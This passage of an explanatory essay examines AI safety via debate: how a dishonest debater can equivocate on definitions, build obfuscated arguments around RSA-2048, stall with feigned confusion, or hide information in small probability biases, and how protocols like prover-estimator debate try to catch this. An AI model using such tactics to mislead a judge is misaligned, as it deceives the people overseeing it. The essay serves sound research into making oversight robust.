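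A dishonest debater could also demand detail down to the nanometre. In three dimensions, a grid ten times finer has a thousand times as many cells, so demands for more detail soon make the simulation too large to run. The post does not work out the incentives. One possibility is to set a maximum level of detail and treat any demand beyond it as a claim of ignorance, which the debater would have to justify.

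## Whether debate's theoretical guarantees survive

Irving and colleagues proved their PSPACE theorem for a game in which nobody can challenge the meaning of a word. Adding such challenges could change how hard a question the game can settle when both sides play perfectly, and it could also let the wrong debater win. These two effects need separate arguments, because a game can be extremely hard to solve and still favor the more skilled liar. The published proofs don't cover such challenges, so applying them here is an extrapolation.

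### How hard a question the game can settle

Suppose a debate with challenges lasts at most 130 rounds, and the debaters together write at most 1,000 characters per round. The transcript then has at most 130,000 characters. The number of possible transcripts is enormous, but a computer with enough memory for a few of them could work out who wins. It follows one possible debate to the end, runs the judge's program to get a verdict, then goes back to the last statement and tries an alternative. Once it has tried every alternative at some point in the debate, it records only who wins from there. The debater whose turn it is wins if at least one alternative leads to a win for them. The computer can then reuse the memory that held everything beyond that point.

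Barnes and colleagues use this backtracking search to show that basic debate cannot go beyond PSPACE. The search works the same way whether a statement is an argument, a challenge or a definition. If the judge rules on a word halfway through, the computer runs the judge's program at that point and adds the ruling to the transcript. So debate with challenges stays within PSPACE as long as the number of rounds, the length of each statement and the judge's running time all grow polynomially with the length of the question.

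Debate that allows challenges to definitions also keeps all of its power on formal problems. The theorem lets the designer choose the judge's program, and if that program dismisses every such challenge, the debaters are playing the original game.

The search assumes that debaters take turns and see the whole transcript. The 2020 rules let both debaters write at once, which requires a more complicated theoretical argument. Cross-examination hides later rounds from saved copies of the debaters, which is how debate reaches NEXP.

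Limiting the depth of nesting is not enough to keep the number of rounds polynomial. With three rounds per subdebate, 20 levels of nesting can stretch a ten-round debate to about 52 billion rounds. That transcript would be too long to store, but the debaters might only need to keep one page with the current claim, the definitions in force and the unfinished subdebates, and could erase everything else.

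Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, in *Alternation* (1981), studied computations in which "there is" steps alternate with "for every" steps, as turns alternate in a debate. They showed that these computations solve exactly the problems in PSPACE if they must finish in polynomial time. With no time limit but only a polynomial amount of memory, they solve exactly the problems in EXPTIME, which are the problems an ordinary computer can solve in exponential time.

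The EXPTIME result depends on a page having a limited number of possible texts. A page of ten bits has 1,024 possible states. A computer can list them all, mark the finished debates with their winners, and go through the list repeatedly. On each pass, it marks a state as a win for the debater whose turn it is if some move leads to a state already marked as a win for that debater, and as a loss if every move leads to a state already marked as a win for the opponent. The computer can stop when a pass marks no new states, so it needs at most 1,024 passes. A page of *n* bits has 2ⁿ states, so it needs at most 2ⁿ passes.

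The states left unmarked are those from which neither side can force a win and the debate can go on forever. Chandra and colleagues handle endless play with a counter. A debater who can force a win can do so within as many rounds as there are states, so a judge who stops the debate at that point cuts off no winning strategy.

Unlimited challenges probably make debate more powerful, since EXPTIME contains PSPACE and is probably larger, but the extra power comes from debates that can last exponentially long. Even a page of 250 characters, using only 26 letters and a space, has more than 10³⁵⁷ possible states. Designers who limit the number of challenges give up this extra power, but no judge would live long enough to use it.

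### The step that equivocation breaks

When Alice gives a false total in the prime game, at least one of her two counts is also false, so Bob always has something to attack. Li and colleagues generalize this argument. In their model, every subquestion has exactly one correct answer, yes or no, and everyone agrees before the debate on a rule for combining the answers. If the answers to the subquestions are correct, the rule must produce the correct answer to the main question.

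Suppose Alice's main answer is wrong. Her answers to the subquestions have to combine into her main answer, or she loses immediately. If they were all correct, they would combine into the correct main answer, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob can pick a wrong one and repeat the argument there, until the debate reaches a question that the judge can answer directly.

"There are two primes between 5 and 10" has no single truth value, so the argument shows only that on every reading some subclaim is false. Which subclaim is false can differ between readings, and in the example of the false count of five, no subclaim is false on every reading.

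Bob can be sure of attacking a false subclaim only if Alice commits to a reading first, which is what cross-examination makes her do.

### A subclaim about consistency

Debaters could also write the missing assumption into the argument. Anyone who argues from "X" and "X implies Y" to Y would have to add a third subclaim, "X has the same reading in both places." As before, X1 is true but doesn't imply Y, and X2 is false but does imply Y. That gives four ways to read the argument:

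| "X" uses | "X implies Y" uses | "X" | "X implies Y" | "Same reading in both places" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | X1 | True | **False** | True |
| X2 | X2 | **False** | True | True |
| X1 | X2 | True | True | **False** |
| X2 | X1 | **False** | **False** | **False** |

Every row now contains a false subclaim. Most have exactly one, but the bottom row has three because it uses each reading where that reading fails. The row with X1 and then X2 shows the dishonest debater's trick with the primes.

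This is still not enough, because Bob doesn't know which row Alice will choose, and no subclaim is false in all four. If he attacks the consistency claim, Alice can reply that she includes 5 in both places. That makes the claim true, so she wins under the 2020 rules, even though her addition is wrong on this reading.

Alice should therefore have to state her reading when she makes the argument: "'Between 5 and 10' excludes 5 in both places." That leaves her with a single row, and Bob attacks the count of two. If she defends the count by including 5, she contradicts her own argument, and the judge only has to look back one round to see it. Alternatively, the debaters could return to the main argument after the dispute about consistency, with Alice's answer binding. Either rule gives every subclaim one truth value before Bob has to choose, as the proof requires.

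Each ambiguous word adds only one subclaim, so the extra subclaims don't threaten the PSPACE bound. But the 2020 rules allow at most four subclaims in an argument, so an argument that uses two for its premises has only two left for ambiguous words.

The bigger difficulty is that the new subclaim is itself an English sentence, so its words can be ambiguous too. Alice might say that "safe" means "nobody falls ill" in both places, but "ill" might include headaches in only one of them. She would then need another subclaim about "ill". As with definitions in general, this ends only when the debaters reach words that the judge accepts as clear.

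Gradual shifts in meaning are harder to catch than sudden ones. Suppose "an acceptable risk" means 2% at the start of a debate about the reservoir, and in each round the dishonest debater uses the phrase for a risk one tenth larger than before. A judge who compares neighbouring rounds might reasonably treat 2% and 2.2% as the same reading. After ten steps, the phrase means about 5.2%. A judge should compare each use of a disputed phrase with the original one, even if this means rereading an early round.

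### Definitions that change the question

A debate can be consistent throughout and still answer the wrong question. Suppose a water company asks whether a plan for its reservoir is "safe" because it wants to know whether people would fall ill. A dishonest debater persuades the judge that the plan is "safe" if it clears the algae without breaking any law. Every later subclaim may be true on this definition, and "yes" may be the correct answer to the redefined question, but that answer doesn't tell the company what it wanted to know.

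The model used by Li and colleagues rules this out for ordinary subclaims. The combining rule must give the correct answer to the original question, and a debater loses immediately if their proposed breakdown fails this check. Debate designers could treat definitions similarly, though none of the published protocols seems to. A debater who defines a word in the question would also have to defend a bridging claim that their answer under this definition is also the answer to the original question. The opponent could attack this claim like any other subclaim.

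The definition wouldn't have to match the original meaning exactly, but the rule would block any definition that makes a debater's own case easier than it should be. A debater arguing that the plan is safe could use a stricter definition, such as "nobody has any symptoms at all", because a plan that passes this test is also safe in the company's sense. A debater arguing that it is unsafe could use a looser one, such as "nobody dies", because a plan that fails even this test is unsafe. The rule would block the definition about algae and laws, since a legal plan that clears the algae can still make people ill.

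If the plan would give a few people a mild stomach upset, it fails the strict test and passes the loose one. Neither debater can win with an easy bridging claim, so they have to argue about what the company meant by "safe".

Li and colleagues let their check reject a breakdown that is correct but hard to verify. A judge could likewise reject any definition whose bridging claim is too technical to assess. Some honest debaters would then have to look for a plainer definition, but this seems a reasonable tradeoff for keeping the original question.

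The bridging rule makes sense only if the original question has an answer. "Are viruses alive?" may not have one until somebody chooses a definition. In that case, debate can establish only a conditional answer, such as "If life requires metabolism, viruses are not alive", and the judge should report the condition along with the answer. It would also help to choose the definition before the debaters know which answers they will defend, because a debater who has already answered "yes" has a reason to prefer a definition that makes "yes" correct.

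### Claims that only some people accept

Many words have borderline cases even when everyone agrees on the general meaning. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues offered a way to deal with these cases in a protocol called doubly-efficient debate. The oracle that stands for human judgement can answer "yes" with a fixed probability, which represents the share of people who would say yes.

In their example, a researcher asks an AI system to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions tell the system to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and people may disagree about whether a flaw is clear. The debaters go through the instructions one step at a time:

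1. Alice states the probability that people would answer "yes" at this step, given the earlier steps that it depends on. For one study, she says that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw.
2. Each debater gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of the other. They add the numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. Neither side can control the result.
3. If the result is at most Alice's probability, the step counts as a "yes". Here 0.3 is below 0.75, so Alice leaves the study out.
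4. Bob can stop the debate at any step and dispute Alice's probability. The judge then puts the question to many people. If the share who say yes is close enough to Alice's figure, she wins, and otherwise Bob wins.
5. If Bob never objects, the outcome of the last step decides the debate.

This is useful for words like "clear", "safe" and "ill". The debaters don't have to agree on where such a word stops applying, because they are only predicting how many people would apply it to a particular case. In effect, the protocol replaces a fixed truth value with a fixed probability.

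Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long review, so the theorem limits how much they can matter. A procedure is *K*-Lipschitz if shifting the probabilities of the oracle's answers by some amount changes the probability of the final answer by less than *K* times as much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write this condition as

|P(M says yes with oracle O) − P(M says yes with oracle O′)| < K × (largest difference between O and O′ on any question),

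where M is the procedure and O′ is any other oracle.

Suppose a procedure has 100 steps and succeeds only if people accept every one. It succeeds about 37% of the time if 99% of people accept each step, and always if everyone does. A shift of one percentage point in acceptance therefore changes the success rate by 63 points, so *K* is at least 63. Now suppose a procedure asks 1,000 people whether a study is flawed and follows the majority, and that 70% of people think it is. The result hardly changes until opinion shifts by about 20 points, so *K* is only about 5, and would still be about 5 with a million people.

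For a fixed *K*, the number of questions the judge has to ask people doesn't grow with the length of the procedure. It does grow with the square of *K*, so the 100-step chain needs about 4,000 times as many questions as a procedure with a *K* of 1. Even if only the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power, the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises this figure.

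The numbers in the proof are far from practical. Even if *K* is 1, Alice's probability has to be within about 0.17 percentage points of the share the judge measures, and the judge needs around 20 million answers to measure it.

Ambiguous words fit the protocol less well than vague ones. Suppose half of people take "between 5 and 10" to include 5. They accept the count of two but reject the addition, and the other half do the opposite. If a procedure asks a different person about each claim and accepts a total of five when both answer "yes", it will accept that total 25% of the time. This is within the theorem's limit, which requires the procedure to accept a wrong answer less than a third of the time, so a single equivocation isn't enough to break the guarantee.

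But the figure should be zero, since nobody who sticks to one reading accepts both claims. A procedure that accepted a false conclusion whenever any one of five such arguments succeeded would accept it 76% of the time. Designers could avoid this by asking each person about both claims together. They would also have to show everyone the same text, because a debater who could add "counting 5" for one group and "not counting 5" for another might get nearly everyone to accept both claims.

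The protocol also doesn't help when most people misunderstand a word. When a statistician calls a result "significant", many readers take this to mean "important". If 90% of the people the judge asks make this mistake, their answer counts as correct under the theorem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate could work with an oracle that gets some questions wrong. Irving's rule for blocking questions later addressed this problem.

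Debaters have some freedom even when the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, studied a debater who shifts the reported probabilities by less than the protocol's tolerance. These small biases don't affect who wins, but they can carry information about something the judge never asked about. Each round carries only a tiny amount, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues suggest checking for a persistent bias across several rounds, which makes more work for the judge. In a dispute about words, a debater might similarly pick, from several acceptable definitions that all give the right verdict, the one that makes a risk sound smallest.

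Later protocols kept the idea that small errors should not change the answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) identifies this stability as critical for training, and the 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues lets a debater reject an argument for being too sensitive to such errors. But as UK AISI points out, prover-estimator debate drops the counterarguments that the original game allowed, and nobody yet knows whether they can be restored without losing the protocol's advantages. Because a challenge to a definition is a counterargument, debaters currently cannot make one in this protocol.

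### Human judgement as a black box

A debater can ask people whether a plan is safe, but can't write down the rule they use to decide. Proofs about debate therefore have to treat human judgement as a black box. In complexity theory, a proof *relativises* if it still works when everyone can consult the same black box. Irving argued in 2025 that proofs about debate need to relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

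Without this requirement, there would be less reason to have two debaters. Complexity theorists showed decades ago that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. Their proof translates logic into arithmetic, with 1 for "true", 0 for "false", *xy* for "*x* and *y*", and 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) for "*x* or *y*". These formulas also give values for other numbers. If *x* is 3 and *y* is 4, "*x* and *y*" is 12 and "*x* or *y*" is −5.

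The verifier can catch a false polynomial by testing it on a random number. Two different polynomials of degree 10 in one variable can agree on at most ten numbers, so if the verifier picks at random from a million numbers, a false polynomial has at most a 10 in 1,000,000 chance of passing.

People can't answer questions that give a statement a value other than true or false. They can say whether a plan is safe if it harms fish, and whether it is safe if it doesn't, but not whether it is safe if "it harms fish" has the value 3. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the single-prover theorem is false once the computation can consult a black box.

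The PSPACE theorem for debate still holds, because the judge only has to answer ordinary questions about the debaters' statements. The backtracking search also still works, because the computer can consult the black box whenever it needs a ruling on a word. So debate with a limited number of challenges to definitions stays within PSPACE even if people make the rulings, provided the PSPACE computer it is compared with can consult them too.

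None of this prevents equivocation. A black-box judge returns a verdict on a piece of text, and it might return "true" for both "There are two primes between 5 and 10" and "The two ranges don't overlap". If those verdicts are correct by definition, then there are five primes up to 10, and an honest debater would have to argue for five. The theorem guarantees that debate reaches the conclusion that follows from the judge's answers, but this is useful only if the judge understood the questions.

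Theorists have recently found ways to use a single prover instead of two debaters. Debate assumes two equally capable AI systems, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic, so *How to Avoid Debate* presents single-prover proofs for computations that consult human judgement or the web. Li and colleagues describe recent proofs that need extra assumptions, either that the computation is robust, as in the rewinding protocol, or that the black box it consults has a suitable algebraic structure. A single prover has no opponent to object to its wording, so the verifier would have to notice an ambiguous word without help.

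## Whether a dispute about definitions can be made intractable

If every word in a false argument has a fixed meaning, the argument must contain a false step, but the honest debater still has to find it. In the prime game, Bob can find it by counting. On harder questions, both debaters may know that an argument is flawed but have no practical way to find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument, and their rules against ambiguity do not prevent it.

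### A flaw that neither debater can find

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. Cryptographers published it as a challenge to find those primes. As of September 2026, the largest challenge number of this kind that anyone had factored had 862 bits, while RSA-2048 has 2,048. Cook's figures in *New RSA number factored* imply that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take more than eight billion times as much work.

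Yet a computer can show almost instantly that RSA-2048 is not prime, because there are tests for this that don't look for factors. If an odd number *n* is prime, then 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*. For 15, 2¹⁴ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4. So 15 is not prime, and nothing in the calculation mentions 3 or 5. (A few composite numbers pass this simple test, so mathematicians use stricter versions.)

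Two debaters are asked whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater says yes, runs a test and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says no and offers two subclaims, that no prime factor lies below some number X and that none lies above it.

The example needs a small repair because RSA-2048 has one prime factor below its square root and one above, so the honest debater can name a subclaim that must be false wherever X is. The dishonest debater should instead claim only that there is no prime factor below the square root, which would imply that the number is prime. X then splits this smaller range at a point where the one factor in it is equally likely to be on either side.

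Now the honest debater can only say that one of the subclaims must be wrong. Anyone who could reliably identify the wrong one could also factor RSA-2048, because about 1,000 halvings would narrow the range to a single number. A debater who guesses each time has about one chance in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of ending at the factor. If the debater ends at any other number, the judge finds that it does not divide RSA-2048, and the dishonest debater wins.

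The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, saying that some step is wrong but nobody can tell which. A judge who checks a few steps will find no mistakes in the honest argument and almost certainly none in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate, because the honest debater could probably convince the judge that a mistake in a proof about primality tests would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. They were more worried about their physics puzzles. As far as they could tell, someone could build an obfuscated argument for every puzzle they were studying, and the honest arguments looked much the same as the obfuscated ones. The honest argument trees they published had around 30 claims each, even with less than half of the tree filled in. At the bottom of a tree, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident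 to side with the honest debater.

They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second assertion is false. If A is false, the first is false and the second counts as true, because logicians treat an "if" statement with a false condition as true. The debater can split both assertions again using new uncertain statements, which gives four assertions, one of them false. Ten rounds of splitting give 1,024 assertions, still with only one false, and the debater doesn't know which it is.

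It is unclear how widely this recipe works outside formal logic. In a later comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes thought the recipe might well fail for some claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured.

### What debaters with limited computing power can settle

The PSPACE theorem still holds because its honest debater has unlimited computing power and would factor the number. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, people can trust debate only on questions in the complexity class MA.

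MA stands for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin writes a proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time and may toss coins as he does so. Without the coins, this would be NP. Debate was supposed to let a judge rely on an argument tree too large for anyone to write out, but with limited debaters it covers roughly the arguments that they could have written out in full for someone to check.

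A commenter proposed that both debaters write out their whole arguments at the start and then quote each other. The reply was that this works and is close to how the team would expect to run debates in practice, but it takes as long as the argument does.

The restriction also matters outside complexity theory. Barnes and Christiano think that on many questions an expert can justifiably be 90% confident but could not, in any reasonable time, write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. The expert may rely on concepts that took years to learn, and may trust them because they have worked before.

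### Clear definitions that nobody can apply

Barnes and Christiano treat ambiguity and obfuscation as separate problems. Asking whether a dispute about a definition can be obfuscated is an extrapolation from their work.

There is a good argument that a dispute about definitions can't be made intractable. Obfuscation needs a claim whose truth neither debater can work out, but debaters can work out what a speaker means by a word. When Alice says that her "between" excludes 5, she is making a choice that everyone can read. If the choice is unclear, Bob can ask her, or ask a saved copy of her. So she can't hide a flaw in the meaning of a word that she defines herself.

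A dishonest debater can hide an intractable problem in the question of what a word applies to. Mathematicians call a number "rough" if it has no prime factors below some chosen limit. Suppose the limit is X, and the dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is rough and that it has no prime factor between X and its square root. Any judge who knows what a prime is can understand the definition, and a debate about its wording would end in a round or two. One of the two claims must be false because RSA-2048 is composite, but the honest debater can't tell which.

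Checking whether two definitions are equivalent can be just as hard. A health agency might count people as ill if they have a fever together with a rash or a cough. A water company might count them as ill if they have both a fever and a rash, or both a fever and a cough. These definitions cover the same people, which anyone can confirm by going through the eight combinations of three symptoms. With 30 symptoms, the same check would involve more than a billion combinations.

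Logicians call such checklists Boolean formulas, and deciding whether two of them always agree is coNP-complete. A problem is in coNP if a "no" answer has a proof that can be checked quickly. Here, the proof is a single patient who is ill under one definition but not the other. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as any other in coNP, so no method can always solve it in polynomial time unless P equals NP.

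Debate handles this well if the debaters have unlimited computing power. Alice says that the definitions agree, so she must say that they agree for patients with a fever and for patients without one. Bob picks the group in which they differ, and after 30 choices the judge has a single patient to consider. But a Bob with limited computing power may know that two definitions differ and be unable to find a case. For example, nothing satisfies the definition "a number greater than itself". Something does satisfy "a number between 1 and RSA-2048 that divides RSA-2048", but naming it would mean factoring RSA-2048. (Both definitions can be written as Boolean formulas by treating each binary digit of the number as a yes-or-no condition.)

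A coNP-complete problem can still have easy cases. Chip designers routinely use software to solve this problem when they check that two large circuits do the same thing. Debates about symptoms would rarely be hard in this way by accident, but a dishonest debater would look for the hard cases.

Definitions that refer to computer programs can make disputes even harder to settle. The company's dosing software might count as "sound" if no sequence of sensor readings can make it release too much of the chemical. In general, no method can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave identically. Such a method could also be used to determine which programs stop, which Alan Turing proved is impossible. For any program P, we could compare a program that runs P and then prints "done" with one that runs forever and prints nothing. The two behave identically only if P never stops. Such questions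 lie outside PSPACE and even NEXP, so debate's guarantees do not cover them, however powerful the debaters are.

Real dosing software runs on a machine with limited memory, so in principle someone could check every state it can reach, but this is infeasible because even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

In principle, definitions are no more dangerous than other claims, since the dishonest debater could replace "rough" with its definition and make the same argument. But a definition can hide how hard a claim is to judge. "The controller is sound" is short and looks like something a judge could assess. A protocol could require debaters who introduce a term to show the judge how to tell whether it applies in the case at hand. That would rule out "rough", but it wouldn't help with the wording of the original question. If the company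 asks whether its software can ever release too much of the chemical, the debaters can't replace that with an easier question.

### Accusing the opponent of obfuscation

A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that an honest debater who can't find the flaw in an argument could still tell the judge that the argument seems designed to hide one. But this suspicion may rest on instinct, which is hard to convey in a debate. Barnes pointed out that the dishonest argument doesn't have to fool an expert, as long as it looks normal to the judge.

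The accusation should be easier to support when the disputed term has a formal definition. The honest debater can show that anyone who knew which claim about RSA-2048 was false could factor the number. Even a judge who knows little mathematics can follow that argument and then ask the dishonest debater how they know that RSA-2048 is rough.

This does not prove the claim false, since an honest debater may also need to say something that is hard to verify. Someone who knew the two prime factors of RSA-2048 could truthfully say that it has no factor below some smaller limit, and could prove this by revealing them. If the judge insists on such a proof, the honest debater wins whenever a short one exists, so debate can again settle roughly the questions in MA. With an ordinary word like "safe", the honest debater may again have to rely on instinct.

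Barnes wants a protocol that can determine whether the debaters would know which branch contained a flaw if there were one. They would know this for a proof about primality tests, because they have the mathematical concepts to see quickly whether a lemma is right, but not for a list of ranges that might contain a factor.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate doesn't require the honest debater to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe it as follows:

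1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim down into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. Alice gains points if Bob's later estimates, or the judge's ruling in the last round, show that he was wrong in the direction she said. She loses points if he was wrong in the other direction. Later rounds count for more.

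Suppose Alice divides the numbers below the square root of RSA-2048 into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a prime factor. Bob replies that exactly one does, and that each range has a 10% chance of being the one. To score, Alice has to find a range for which 10% is a bad estimate, but she doesn't know where the factor is either. If she picks a range at random, it probably doesn't contain the factor, and Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she then divides that range into ten and repeats the argument, his estimate is off by about one point.

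*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that there is always a Bob whose estimates are, on average, good enough that Alice can't tell them from the truth, and who needs only moderately more computing power than she does. But the bound on his computation grows in proportion to *q* × 2³*ᑫ*, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. If adding three premises about definitions raises *q* from 3 to 6, the bound becomes 1,024 times larger.

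The proof also assumes that Alice knows nothing that Bob couldn't know. Irving accepted in the comments that a prover built on a stronger model could find arguments that the estimator can't defend against. Training is another difficulty. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter model to play the two roles, and the debaters learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator instead of arguing truthfully. Results from a model that small are weak evidence about what much stronger models would do.

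The protocol can also make an honest Alice lose. If her conclusion needs every one of her subclaims, Bob can express slight doubt about each and conclude that the whole argument probably fails. So the guarantee for an honest Alice covers only arguments that are *ρ*-stable. This means that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρ*ε of being wrong. (The 2025 version of the paper defined stability differently, which caused an error in the main theorem. A revision in July 2026 corrected it.)

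An argument that needs all three of its subclaims has a *ρ* of 3. In the worst case, exactly one subclaim is wrong each time, and each subclaim is wrong a third of the time. Then ε is one third, and the conclusion is always wrong.

### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

Li and colleagues' 2026 protocol uses the same quantity more directly. Alice breaks her claim down into subclaims and answers each one. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues there. He doesn't need to judge which subclaim is false.

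The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity. A set of subclaims is a *sensitive block* if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim *i* a weight *tᵢ*, and the sensitivity is the smallest total weight that puts at least 1 on every sensitive block:

*ρ* is the minimum value of *t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t_q*, where every *tᵢ* is at least 0 and the sum of *tᵢ* over *B* is at least 1 for every sensitive block *B*.

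If the conclusion holds only when all three subclaims are true, each subclaim is a sensitive block by itself. Each must therefore have a weight of 1, so *ρ* is 3.

Suppose that Alice's conclusion is true if most of 99 published studies support it, and she says that 66 do. She would have to be wrong about at least 17 of them to reverse the conclusion, since that would leave 49. Bob can give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, so *ρ* is 66/17, or a little under 4. As the number of studies grows with support staying at two-thirds, *ρ* approaches 4. If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 studies support her, a single error reverses the conclusion, and *ρ* is 50.

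Bob picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's main answer is wrong, her wrong answers to the subclaims must form a sensitive block, because correcting all of them would correct the main answer. That block has a weight of at least 1 out of a total of *ρ*, so Bob picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/*ρ*. He has to do this at every level of the tree, so if there are *d* levels, he catches Alice with probability at least *ρ*⁻ᵈ. Repeating the debate enough times makes it as likely as necessary that he catches her at least once.

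Prover-estimator debate promises only that honesty pays on average over many questions, whereas this guarantee holds for each question separately.

Li and colleagues also prove that nobody can do much better while treating human judgement as a black box. Bob and the judge will rarely look at some sensitive block, however they choose which claims to check, and a dishonest Alice can put her errors there. If every step of the tree has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, Bob and the judge together need at least 0.9 × *ρ*ᵈ answers from the black box to be right 95% of the time. This holds even if they can see the whole tree, as long as each claim at the bottom is about a different question.

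### What premises about definitions cost

Li and colleagues do not discuss definitions, but their theorem can be used to work out the effect of adding premises about them. Suppose an argument about the reservoir needs three subclaims at every step, and the debaters add three more at each step about what "safe", "ill" and "dose" mean, for example that each word has the same meaning throughout. Each step's conclusion now needs all six subclaims, so *ρ* rises from 3 to 6. In a tree with four levels, *ρ*ᵈ rises from 81 to 1,296.

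When a conclusion needs every subclaim, *ρ*ᵈ is the number of claims at the bottom of the tree, so sampling saves nothing over checking them all. Four levels of votes among 99 studies would have about 96 million claims at the bottom, but with two-thirds support throughout, Bob would catch a lie in one debate out of 256.

However, a large number of studies does not protect an argument from a bad definition. If all 99 studies use the same wrong definition of "safe", they all fail together. If the whole vote depends on three definitions, *ρ* rises from 4 to 7.

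The figure of 1,296 applies if a premise about a definition takes as many rounds to settle as any other subclaim. The judge could often settle such a premise immediately, and the ruling could then apply to the rest of the debate. The table gives the average number of debates that Bob would need, at most, to catch a false answer in a tree with four levels if he samples larger branches more often.

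| Premises about definitions | Conclusion needs all of 3 other subclaims | Conclusion needs a majority, and Alice claims two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 256 |
| 3 at every step, as hard to settle as other subclaims | 1,296 | 2,401 |
| 3 at every step, which the judge can settle immediately | 201 | 511 |
| 3 at the first step only, which the judge can settle immediately | 84 | 259 |

Disputes about definitions take little work if the debaters settle them early and only once. They take a lot of work if the debaters have to reargue them at every step, or if settling a single definition requires a long debate.

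### Honest arguments that turn on an exact definition

A limit on sensitivity will reject some honest arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* accepts this for its own protocol, which can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are unstable. In their outline of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues note that an unstable argument leads to no answer instead of a false one. They add that the protocol would not be very useful if this happened on a large share of important questions.

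Definitions with many conditions are an example. To count as a planet, an object has to orbit the Sun, be round, and have cleared other objects from its path. An argument that Mars is a planet needs all three conditions, so its *ρ* is 3. An argument that Pluto is not a planet needs only one failed condition. Any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has to include an error about that condition, so Bob knows which condition to check, and *ρ* is 1.

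The same is true of "safe". If a safe plan is one that harms none of 400 species in the reservoir, an argument that the plan is unsafe has a *ρ* of 1, and an argument that it is safe has a *ρ* of 400. A protocol that limits *ρ* to 10 would accept the argument that the plan is unsafe and reject the argument that it is safe, even when the plan is harmless. This bias is reasonable if the company will act only on a "yes", but it would make the protocol a poor way to find out which harmless plan to use.

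Li and colleagues defend the limit by saying people should distrust an argument that depends on every one of many fuzzy judgements. This is persuasive for words like "acceptable" and "clear", but less so for exact definitions, because *ρ* measures how few errors would reverse a conclusion, not how likely those errors are. Even if twelve conditions in a statute are each so clear that a judge would almost never get one wrong, the argument would still have a *ρ* of 12.

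One remedy would be to take the exact claims out of the debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and debate only the fuzzier ones. A debater could use Lean to prove that two checklists of symptoms are equivalent, if a proof of manageable length exists. Bob could also concede any premise he accepts about a definition, and the debaters could then leave it out when they calculate *ρ*. An honest Bob could safely do this when he understands the definition and can apply it, but he should not concede "RSA-2048 is rough".

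*How to Avoid Debate* suggests making computations more robust by rephrasing a question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps when people make occasional mistakes. Rephrasing is riskier when a word's meaning is disputed, because it can change the question. For example, someone worried about the fish would answer "Is the water safe?" and "Will the water make anyone ill?" differently, even though they look like two versions of the same question.

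All of this may be unnecessary for a short statute. If the statute has twelve clear conditions, the company can ask a lawyer to check each one.

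## What experiments and human practice show

No published experiment seems to have compared debates where debaters can challenge a definition with debates where they can't. The available evidence comes from research with other aims and from competitive debating, where students have long argued about what the words in a motion mean.

### Physics puzzles and human debaters

Barnes and colleagues first planned a statistical study. Debaters would take turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk would read the transcripts and choose a winner. The team would then compare these judges with people who had seen no arguments or only one explanation. But the workers rushed. The team switched to clever, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably.

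So the team dropped the comparison and adopted its target of more than 90% correct verdicts, each reached in at most ten minutes. Few debates are needed to test a target this high, because a judge who is right 90% of the time has only a 7% chance of making three or more mistakes in ten debates.

The physics puzzles came from the book *Thinking Physics* and needed little mathematics. The team wanted puzzles that the debaters understood well, that attentive judges often got wrong, and that no single argument could settle.

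Debaters can ask for a definition in order to stall. In one free-text debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if an iceberg's density varied from place to place. The dishonest debater replied, "What do you mean by the density varying?", and added a new question. Barnes and colleagues explain that this debater was pretending not to understand in order to gain time.

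Recursion made questions harder to dodge, but the dishonest debaters then turned to ambiguity, as they did under other rigid formats. Recursion may have encouraged equivocation or exposed equivocation that had gone unnoticed in the confusion of free text. The team did not measure how often debaters equivocated under either format.

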